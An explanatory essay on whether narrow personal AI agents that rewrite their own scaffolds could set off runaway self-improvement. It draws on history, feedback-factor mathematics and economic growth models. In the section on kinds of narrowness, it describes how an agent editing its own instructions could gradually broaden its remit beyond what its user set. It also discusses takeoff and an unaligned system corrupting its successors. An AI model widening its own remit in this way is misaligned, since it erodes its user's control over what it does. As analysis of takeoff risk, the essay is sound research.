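# Could Narrow AI Agents Take Off? Personal Augmentation Systems and Runaway Self-Improvement

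## Narrow agents, personal augmentation and the idea of takeoff

A personal augmentation system is a set of tools, stored memory and software agents that extends what one person can think through and get done. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, opening files, running code and sending messages. Suppose a biologist keeps such a system on her laptop. One agent files her reading notes and retrieves them when she needs them for a draft. When she has to do the same chore a third time, such as extracting gene names from forty papers, the agent writes a small program for it and saves it. After each job, the agent also revises its standing instructions, for example to check the supplementary tables first or not to rely on the abstract for the sample size. It then starts the next week's work with better instructions and more programs.

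Could arrangements like this set off rapid self-improvement, with each gain making the next one easier until AI capability grows much faster than it used to? The usual argument for runaway self-improvement starts from a machine that can do any intellectual work, whereas the biologist's agent files notes.

An agent of this kind consists of a trained model and a scaffold. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network whose abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that a company set during training. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts (written instructions), the tools the model may call, its memory files, the tests, and the code that breaks a job into parts. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the two words as equivalent. When the biologist's agent rewrites its instructions or saves a new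 program, it changes its scaffold but not the model's weights. A model whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen model. If the biologist rents the model from a company that keeps the weights private, she could hardly change them herself.

An agent can rewrite its own scaffold routinely. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the agent attempts a batch of tasks, software groups the failures by type, and the same frozen model then proposes small edits to the scaffold. The system adopts the edits that pass evaluation and logs the rest. The model cannot change the evaluation.

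Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give an example close to the biologist's. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked through simulated office spreadsheets from different regions of a company, which differed in language and content but needed similar calculations. A plug-in let Codex build and keep tools, and it made one for looking up values in batches and one for summarizing. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the job took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers bill for). The running total showed a saving from the second task on, which reached 110,351 tokens and about 23 seconds after five tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that the source's two sets of figures disagree about the resources used on the first task, and that it would take repeated runs to show that the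 tools caused the saving. Even at face value, the figures fit the pattern of an ordinary investment, with extra time and tokens spent at the start and savings later. A runaway would need tools that make further tools easier to build, and a lookup tool that speeds up work on the next spreadsheet doesn't obviously do that.

### Augmentation before language models

The idea of amplifying a mind by machine is about as old as the electronic computer. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compared it to amplifying physical power. A workman with a thousand horsepower at his disposal supplies only about a tenth of one horsepower himself, so engines multiply his power about ten thousand times. Amplifying his intellect by the same ratio would give him an IQ of a million.

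Such a device would amplify selection. Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), took intelligence to be appropriate selection, which means picking the right answer out of all the possible ones. He argued that a machine is not limited to the selections its designer built into it, because selection can happen in two stages. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection, since 2 to the power 15.6 is roughly 50,000. The first choice leads to a much larger one, which shows that a tool can outdo the person who directs it. The example has no self-improvement loop, though, because finding a plumber's number does not improve the directory.

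In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the preparatory work. He had recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He noted that programs could already rival people "in restricted areas", such as proving theorems in plane geometry. He conceded that machines might one day do most thinking alone. Before then, he expected a period of perhaps 15 years, but possibly "10 or 500", in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances.

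Later writers quote the engineer Douglas Engelbart's definition of augmenting human intellect as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his needs require, and to find solutions (*Augmenting Human Intellect*, 1962). Pencil and paper already do this. Nielsen (2015), in notes on Engelbart's report, gives the example of multiplying 721,269,127 by 422,599,421, which most people can't do in their heads but can do routinely on paper. Engelbart counted language, working methods and training as means of augmentation alongside physical tools, so he wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and his equipment. He imagined an architect designing a house at a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which calculates, among other things, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

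Engelbart's report also describes a feedback loop. Its research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. The first prototype was therefore meant to help computer programmers, who would build the later prototypes, and Engelbart went on to run a laboratory on this plan. So the idea that tools might speed up toolmaking entered the field as a process that relied on people and did not involve a generally intelligent machine.

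By the 1990s, software could do some of a clerk's work on its own. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) described a "mail clerk" and a "calendar manager" they had built at the MIT Media Laboratory. Each agent watched its user and stored every situation with the action the user took. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent compared it with the stored cases, picked the action best supported by the few closest matches, and computed its confidence in that choice. If the confidence exceeded a threshold set by the user, the agent suggested the action; if it exceeded a higher threshold, the agent acted without asking. Maes and Kozierok said such an agent can "program itself", but it learned only one person's habits. It could not change its learning method, and programmers had hand-coded the features, such as sender and subject line, that it used to compare messages.

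Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected this tradition to the idea of runaway self-improvement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, improvements to human biology, and interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

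Of the early arguments, this is the most encouraging for narrow agents, because the person supplies the general intelligence and the software can stay limited. But it is only about the starting point, since an augmented person might be cleverer than anyone before and still improve the next round of tools at an ordinary human pace. Vinge quoted an older argument for runaway self-improvement.

### Good's argument, step by step

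The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in a few sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows, with the assumptions about generality marked:

1. Suppose there is an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. (Assumes generality outright.)
2. The design of machines is one of these activities. (Assumes nothing about generality.)
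3. So the machine could design better machines than people can. (Takes its generality from step 1, though skill at design would be enough.)
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. (Assumes that every machine in the chain keeps whatever abilities design requires; and "far behind" means behind across the board.)

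The word "all" in step 1 matters only because it includes machine design. A program that designed AI systems superbly and could do nothing else would also get to step 3. Whether such a program could exist depends on what designing AI systems involves. If it is a self-contained skill, like chess, a narrow agent might master it. If it draws on mathematics, experiment, purchasing and a sense of what is worth building, a machine that can do it begins to resemble Good's general one.

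Step 4 makes a second assumption, unrelated to generality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that Good leaves the repetition implicit, and spells it out: one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. For the chain to run away, each machine must be sufficiently better than the last at designing its successor. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with stating this missing premise, the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

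That premise fails for some loops. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%. After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, even though the program has improved itself and the improvement has helped with further improvement. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

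### Two senses of "narrow"

A chess engine is narrow in ability. It plays chess better than any human but can't write a letter. A system can be narrow in this sense and still be powerful. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future program that translates hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns better than any native speaker, but can only translate. The mail clerk of 1993 was also narrow in ability, though much less capable.

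An agent built on a general-purpose language model and told only to manage a calendar is narrow in its assigned task. The underlying model could also write software or summarize a paper on protein folding, but the agent's instructions exclude those tasks, and its permissions may block them too.

Most personal agents in 2026 are of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index includes only products that can do general-purpose work, so by itself it can't show how common general models are among agents with small jobs. It includes Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because Claude Code can do general tasks by writing code, so an agent's label is a poor guide to what it can do. *Measuring Agents in Production*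 (2025) studied organizations that use agents. In 17 of its 20 case studies, the teams used closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and ten of the teams named Claude or OpenAI models that were then state of the art. The sample is small and may include few agents that resemble a personal assistant. Still, developers have a financial reason to use general models, since renting one for a small job is cheaper than training a small model for that job.

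This makes the agent's narrowness a weaker limit. A limit on ability holds whatever anyone tells the system, but a limit on remit holds only as long as the instructions and permissions in the scaffold stay in place. The biologist's agent edits its own instructions after every job. Unless she keeps the lines that define its remit somewhere the agent cannot write to, the agent may in time broaden that remit, without any ill intent, simply because a broader instruction worked better on an earlier job.

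### What counts as takeoff

The *AI Takeoff* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated the subject, defines takeoff as the process by which an artificial general intelligence goes from some threshold, often "human-level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. That definition rules out takeoff by narrow agents. A looser definition, which leaves the possibility open, is a period in which AI capability grows much faster than before because the gains help produce further gains. Under this definition, three questions that Good's argument combines can be considered separately.

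One question is whether capability grows by feedback at all. Such feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that raises the ability to make further improvements. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include a program that edits its own files, an AI that helps to build a separate successor, cases where people still do almost all of the work, and gains that soon fizzle out. Yampolskiy applied it more narrowly where people are involved. He classed teams of human scientists and AI programs as "indirect" recursive improvement, and hesitated to call it *self*-improvement when the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. That objection has less force for a personal augmentation system, because its purpose is to enhance the scientist, at least in Engelbart's sense of the word.

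The speed of the growth is a separate question. Writers on takeoff call it "soft" if it would last years or decades and "hard" if it would be much quicker. Much depends on the time one trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the equations for such growth, it matters as much as the size of each gain. The biologist's agent can revise its instructions several times in an afternoon, but a company that wants a better model has to train one, which takes weeks or months. A loop with real feedback and a long generation time could run for years without growing fast enough to be called an explosion.

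Ord deliberately sets danger aside to study the dynamics, but he does list reasons for worry. Faster progress in AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public deliberation, and a single unaligned system (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it serves) could corrupt all of its successors. Good's own optimism was conditional. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he wrote that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." But a system's danger doesn't depend only on how fast it improves. A collection of spreadsheet tools could double in usefulness every week without threatening anyone, while an agent that holds the password to a bank account can do serious harm on its first day, without having improved at anything.

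## When a loop of improving tools keeps growing: the mathematical models

The biologist's agent takes part in at least four feedback loops, and one trip round a loop can take anything from seconds to decades.

1. The agent rewrites its scaffold, as the biologist's does after every job. A round takes seconds to hours, depending mostly on how long it takes to test the edit.
2. The user learns to work with the agent. The biologist finds out which jobs she can hand over and how to word a request, so she gets more from the same software. As with any skill, this takes days to months.
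3. Records of use train the next model. The company that supplies the model may collect examples of drafts that users accepted or corrected, and train a successor partly on them. This takes months.
4. The user builds better tools or models. For a biologist this may mean a script written over a weekend. For an engineer at an AI company it may mean a better way to train the next model, which takes months, or a successor to today's chip-printing machines, which Ord puts at decades.

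Engelbart's plan to equip programmers first was a version of the fourth loop. The durations are rough, but they differ so much that precision hardly matters.

### Iterated amplification: the third loop made deliberate

A model trained on records of use learns from whatever people happened to do. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to deliberately produce better records. They wanted to train AI for tasks such as designing a transit system, where no single person can judge answers well enough to train it. Their method, iterated amplification, trains an assistant to imitate a person who is helped by copies of the same assistant.

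A person, H, splits a question into subquestions, passes those to copies of an assistant, X, and composes an answer from the replies. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this combination of H and the copies. They train X to predict, by itself, the answer that the combination gives. H then works with copies of the improved X, which makes the combination better again and gives X a new target to learn.

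At the start X answers at random, so H has to ignore it and X learns only what H can answer unaided. Suppose H always uses two copies of X. The first trained X imitates one person, the second imitates a person with two such helpers, which makes three people, and the third imitates seven. The team grows exponentially even though H's own ability stays the same, and after ten rounds X imitates 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, people.

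*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post that summarizes Christiano's scheme, uses a personal assistant as its example. One copy of the assistant schedules the client's team meetings, another chooses lunch, a third balances the budget, and a person combines the results. The post assumes that the first trained assistant can already do the whole job at close to human level, so its version of the scheme would not help someone starting from narrow abilities. The 2018 method does not assume this, but it needs a set of questions broad enough to include every subquestion that H might ask.

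Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training X took tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples, though the computation per question roughly doubled. So the loop can be stable when a good way of splitting the problem exists. The experiments were not designed to test whether people can split up interesting real problems like this.

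The loop also needs H and the copies together to keep outperforming a single copy. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used its move predictor to search ahead, then trained the predictor to guess what the search would choose. After enough iterations it reached a fixed point, where searching no longer changed the predictor's choices, so the predictor had nothing left to learn from the search.

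### The feedback factor

In his November 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics to distinguish loops that stop from loops that keep going. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step except the last, when it began doubling every two minutes. By then k was 1.0006, and the count would have levelled off again if k had been 0.9994.

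For tools, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. If the first round brings a gain g, the second brings kg, the third k²g, and so on. When k is below 1 the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g/(1 − k).

The total is 1.25g when k = 0.2 and 10g when k = 0.9. When k = 1, every round adds another g, and when k is above 1, each round adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit in both cases.

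Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code has a low k. In Yudkowsky's version, an optimizing compiler (a program that turns other programs into fast machine instructions), k is zero, because the faster compiler produces the same code as the old one, only sooner. The exception is a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization, which will get a little further once it is faster. If the first speed-up is 20% and each further gain is a fifth as large as the one before, the total goes from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

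Most tools the biologist's agent builds probably have a k close to zero, like Codex's spreadsheet tools. A tool for testing new tools would have a higher k.

A loop with k below 1 can still matter. At k = 0.9 an initial gain grows tenfold before levelling off, and at k = 0.9994 it would grow about 1,667-fold. How long this takes depends on the length of each round. At k = 0.9, nine tenths of the total gain arrives within 22 rounds, which is about a day if a round takes an hour and eleven years if it takes six months.

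Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketched a possible argument for a low k. In many search problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back log(1,000), about 6.9 units. If it reinvests those, it has 1,006.9 units to work with, and the logarithm of that is 6.91, so the reinvestment gains it almost nothing. He contrasted this with the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its discoveries and so behaves as if k were slightly above 1. Both are arguments by example, and they don't establish whether an AI's work on itself is more like the search problems or the economy.

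A constant k is a simplification in any case. One neutron is like another, but nobody can apply the same software improvement twice to the same line of code, and later improvements tend to be harder to find. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the rising difficulty into a similar number,

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and adoption, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains grow from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the biologist's agent drafts ten new tools a week and she has time to check two, χ is roughly 0.2. If the agent drafts twenty and she can still check only two, χ falls to roughly 0.1.

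Because σ changes, a loop can be self-amplifying at first but not later. Burtsev measures progress x from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and in his reference case sets σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, for example, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 halfway there. A new method could move the limit and restart the process. In the formula, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress alone is poor evidence that a loop has passed the threshold.

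Burtsev's analysis of several linked actors matters more for personal agents, because saved programs and instructions are easy to copy. Suppose each improvement to the biologist's system leads to 0.6 further improvements in her own system. Alone, her loop fades after multiplying the first gain by 2.5. If she shares tools with a colleague in the same position, and each improvement in one system also leads to 0.5 improvements in the other, then every improvement leads to 1.1 more in total, and the pair keeps growing although neither system would alone. For larger groups, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix and checks whether its spectral radius, here its largest eigenvalue, exceeds 1. The 0.5 may be too high, because a shared tool adds almost nothing if the colleague's agent has already written much the same one, which may well happen when two people rent the same model for similar work.

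### From rounds to growth curves

Economists who model self-improving AI usually leave out the rounds and write a single equation for the rate of improvement:

dA/dt = cA^r

A is some measure of how good the AI is, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent r determines how much the rate of improvement rises as the AI gets better, since doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r.

- If r is below 1, A keeps growing but each doubling eventually takes longer than the one before. With r = 0 it grows in a straight line, and with r = ½ it grows as the square of time.
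- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With r = 2, c = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has a vertical asymptote at t = 1.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. By the date of the asymptote, some factor left out of the equation must have become dominant.

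To find out what r might be, modellers start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41%. The exponent β (beta), above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

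Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the AI's efficiency, meaning the research work it does per unit of computing. If A stands for that efficiency, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore approaches an asymptote whenever λ exceeds β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one. With illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so if the first takes a year, the asymptote comes after 7.7 years. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and there is no asymptote.

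Nearly all of this depends on the substitution L = CA. If a fixed number of people do the research, L does not grow with A, and r is only 1 − β, which is always below 1. Research that AI only partly automates falls somewhere between these two cases. The biologist's own hours are fixed in the same way as the number of researchers.

The substitution also implicitly assumes that the AI can do all the tasks that research requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains from capability gains. Efficiency gains get more AI labour out of the same computers, much as population growth would supply more researchers. Capability gains widen the set of research tasks that AI can do at all. Growth in A in the derivation is an efficiency gain, and Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a better name for what the derivation describes. If an agent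 can only file notes, doubling A just doubles the amount of filing, which counts as research labour in Jones's sense only if filing is all that research involves.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a condition of this type with current numbers. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, for instance from better algorithms to more capable AI and from there to faster improvement of algorithms. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research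 by at least 15% for this to happen. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop was below the threshold in September 2026. They find signs that it is getting stronger, and they describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. The calculation also applies to companies that train their own models. A personal system that edits only its scaffold lacks the step from better algorithms to a better model, so its loop is probably weaker.

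### Why the length of a round decides so much

Fermi's pile was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the chain reaction could not sustain itself without the delayed ones, and their delay slowed its growth. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is about 1,200 times as fast as the pile's actual growth, with the same k.

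AI improvement has delays too, since a better system has to be built, tested and put to work before it can help with the next. In Burtsev's equations, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R) divided by the delay. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much anyone spends on research.

Ord shows that rounds of finite length also change which kinds of growth are possible. With r = 2 in continuous time, A goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If the improvement instead arrives in rounds that last one unit each, and each round adds A² to A, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, which is much faster than exponential growth. Yet there is no asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

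So an asymptote requires the rounds to get shorter. Write T_n for the length of the nth round and ΔA_n for the gain it brings. Ord proves that A has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two things hold:

- the round lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite time, and
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the round lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below that total even after infinitely many rounds. If the round lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

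Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These lengths add up to infinity, though slowly, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Suppose instead that each round takes half as long as the last, but the gains are only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Then there is an asymptote, at twice the length of the first round. Each round also takes half as long as the last in an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double computer speed in two years and then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so all the doublings happen within four years.

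Testing an edit, training a model or building a factory takes some time however clever the system is, so real rounds have a minimum length. Any fixed minimum, even one second, rules out an asymptote. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which only requires the gain per round to rise more than in proportion to A. In the equation dA/dt = cA^r, faster-than-exponential growth always brings an asymptote, because both occur whenever r is above 1. Once rounds have a minimum length, very fast growth without an asymptote becomes the normal case.

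Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential at its usual pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement shorten and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as the possible improvements run out. These limits don't make the process safe. Even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

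Rewriting the scaffold has by far the shortest rounds of the four loops around the biologist, but in the theorem's terms its total gain is probably finite, so the short rounds are unlikely to produce a runaway. Ord thinks it very unlikely that a fixed agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would take off. The scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research, so the gains from improving it would soon run out if nothing else changed.

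He adds a warning about measurement that applies especially to narrow agents. Suppose the filing agent makes one mistake in every 100 notes, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of notes between mistakes has gone to infinity, and a graph of it would have a vertical asymptote, but the agent's accuracy has only risen from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. A narrow measure can therefore go to infinity while the agent still can't do anything except file notes.

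### How far a frozen model can go

A scaffold can include almost anything, so it isn't obvious that gains from improving it must run out. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), they must if the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. Suppose an agent revises its work in rounds, and the quality of the work is scored from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.4 now, future gains can't total more than 0.6, so at most 60 rounds can bring a gain of 0.01 or more. The practical ceiling may be well below 1, because the agent can't do better than the best result within its reach. Gains can continue at a steady size only if the set of reachable changes keeps growing, and even then they may shrink, since each addition may be worth less than the last.

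Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give an example of how the set of changes an agent can reach could grow while the model's weights stay frozen. An agent is held up by a flaky test, one that passes or fails partly by chance. Midway through the job, it writes a small script that runs the suspect code in isolation. It can then check repairs that it couldn't check before, which lets it reach new changes. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop will not make the hands more dexterous.

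Their conclusion rests on two explicit assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes without altering the weights. The second is that any given weights set a limit on quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. If both hold, a system with a frozen model may improve in jumps for a while but must eventually level off. A safety auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would miss the jumps. A proof checker has confirmed the algebra, but nobody has tested either assumption by measurement.

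The first assumption is plausible, and the flaky test is a fair example of it. But it is hard to tell when an agent has gained a new ability and when it has only worked longer with the abilities it had. Writing a unit test (a short program that checks one piece of code) looks like ordinary reasoning, while running it looks like using a new tool. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to make this distinction. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would avoid this problem by keeping one model fixed and giving it four scaffolds in turn. The first provides no tools, the second lets the model run tests, the third also lets it search code, and the fourth lets it write tools and keep them for later rounds. If the model solves tasks with the richer scaffolds that it fails with the poorer ones, however many attempts it gets, then scaffolds do extend what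 a fixed model can do.

The paper's only data are about revision in general. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each had four rounds to fix 55 real software faults. For Sonnet, the best share of tests passed so far rose by an average of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in the three later rounds. This decline in gains was predicted, but the average would have fallen anyway because tasks already solved could gain nothing more. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to shrink from one saved change to the next, much as it did in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. People make their big changes first and polish afterwards, with or without an AI, and this explains the pattern at least as well as a fixed set of reachable changes does.

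The second assumption is less likely to hold for a personal system. Any score with a maximum of 1 has a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add that the model's weights determine where that ceiling lies, and this holds only while the scaffold cannot change or replace the model. They mention an exception called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples and then updates its weights on them. SEAL gets past the ceiling, but it gets worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulate. A user who rents her model has an easier way out. When the supplier releases a better one, she changes a line in a settings file, and every tool her agent has built now works with the better model. Her ceiling lasts only until the next release, but relying on releases puts her back in the third and fourth loops, where a round takes months and other people do most of the work.

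The height of the ceiling is also unknown. The proof holds whether the ceiling is just above what today's scaffolds achieve or very far above it. The proof does not hold for measures with no top score, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect those measures to plateau, partly because an agent that keeps working against the same tests will end up fitted to them, but they have not proved this.

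Running more agents on the same model doesn't remove the ceiling either. Choosing the best of several agents' answers gets a user to the best agent's ceiling sooner, but not past it. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents built on Anthropic's models, more than half of them failed on the same 23 of the 55 tasks, and in every round all 30 failed at least one task in common. Sharing tools, as in Burtsev's linked systems, lets one agent build on what another has made. This could take a group of agents to their common ceiling much faster than any of them would get there alone, but someone would still have to supply a better model for them to go beyond it.

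## Does runaway improvement need general ability? The arguments on each side

A system built on a frozen model can improve only so far. Going further takes a better model, and making one takes AI research. That research involves choosing a question, reading what others have tried, writing code, gathering data, finding computing time, running the experiment and deciding whether the result is real. The biologist's filing agent could do the reading and perhaps some of the coding. Whether a collection of such agents could set off runaway improvement depends largely on which steps they leave to people.

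### The cost of leaving steps to people

Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that can't run in parallel limit what extra processors can achieve. Suppose agents do a fraction p of a job s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

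Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If agents do 80 days' worth of the work instantly, people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes 5 times as fast. If agents do 95 days' worth but work only ten times as fast as people, their part takes 9.5 days and the people's part takes 5, so the project goes about 6.9 times as fast. Agents that do a wide range of tasks at modest speed can therefore speed up research more than infinitely fast agents with a narrower range, which is the main reason to think that runaway improvement needs general ability.

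The economist Charles Jones calls the slow steps "weak links". Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these links.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work, but researchers can change the mix. If running an experiment takes almost no work, a team can run a thousand of them instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma, unrelated to Burtsev's σ). At σ = 0 the mix is fixed, and the higher σ is, the more easily an abundance of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

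*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the limit on research output when σ is below 1 and AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, output can rise to at most (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce alone. With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law again, and a = 0.8 gives a factor of 5. More flexibility raises the limit but keeps it finite. With σ = 0.61, a value the paper takes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, the same 80% gives a factor of about 62.

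### A threshold for partial automation

A single speed-up of 5 or 62 times is not a runaway, because nothing feeds back. To bring the feedback in, the growth equation dA/dt = cA^r can be extended to research that people and AI share. The extension here is only an illustration. Suppose AI supplies a share a of the research labour and a fixed number of people, H, supply the rest, and the two combine in what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

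L = (CA)^a H^(1−a)

Doubling CA, the amount of AI labour, multiplies total research labour by 2^a. Putting this L into Jones's equation for research gives

r = 1 + aλ − β.

Growth runs away if r is above 1, which requires aλ to exceed β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the threshold is a = 2/3. If AI supplies half the labour, r is 0.875 and the doublings eventually slow down. If it supplies four fifths, r is 1.1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last, even if people always do the remaining fifth of the research. But if β is 0.8, the threshold is above 1, so even full automation isn't enough. In this model, then, AI that can do all the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a runaway.

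*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a similar result for a whole economy. When σ equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), growth explodes once enough of both research and production is automated, provided the returns to accumulated knowledge are high enough.

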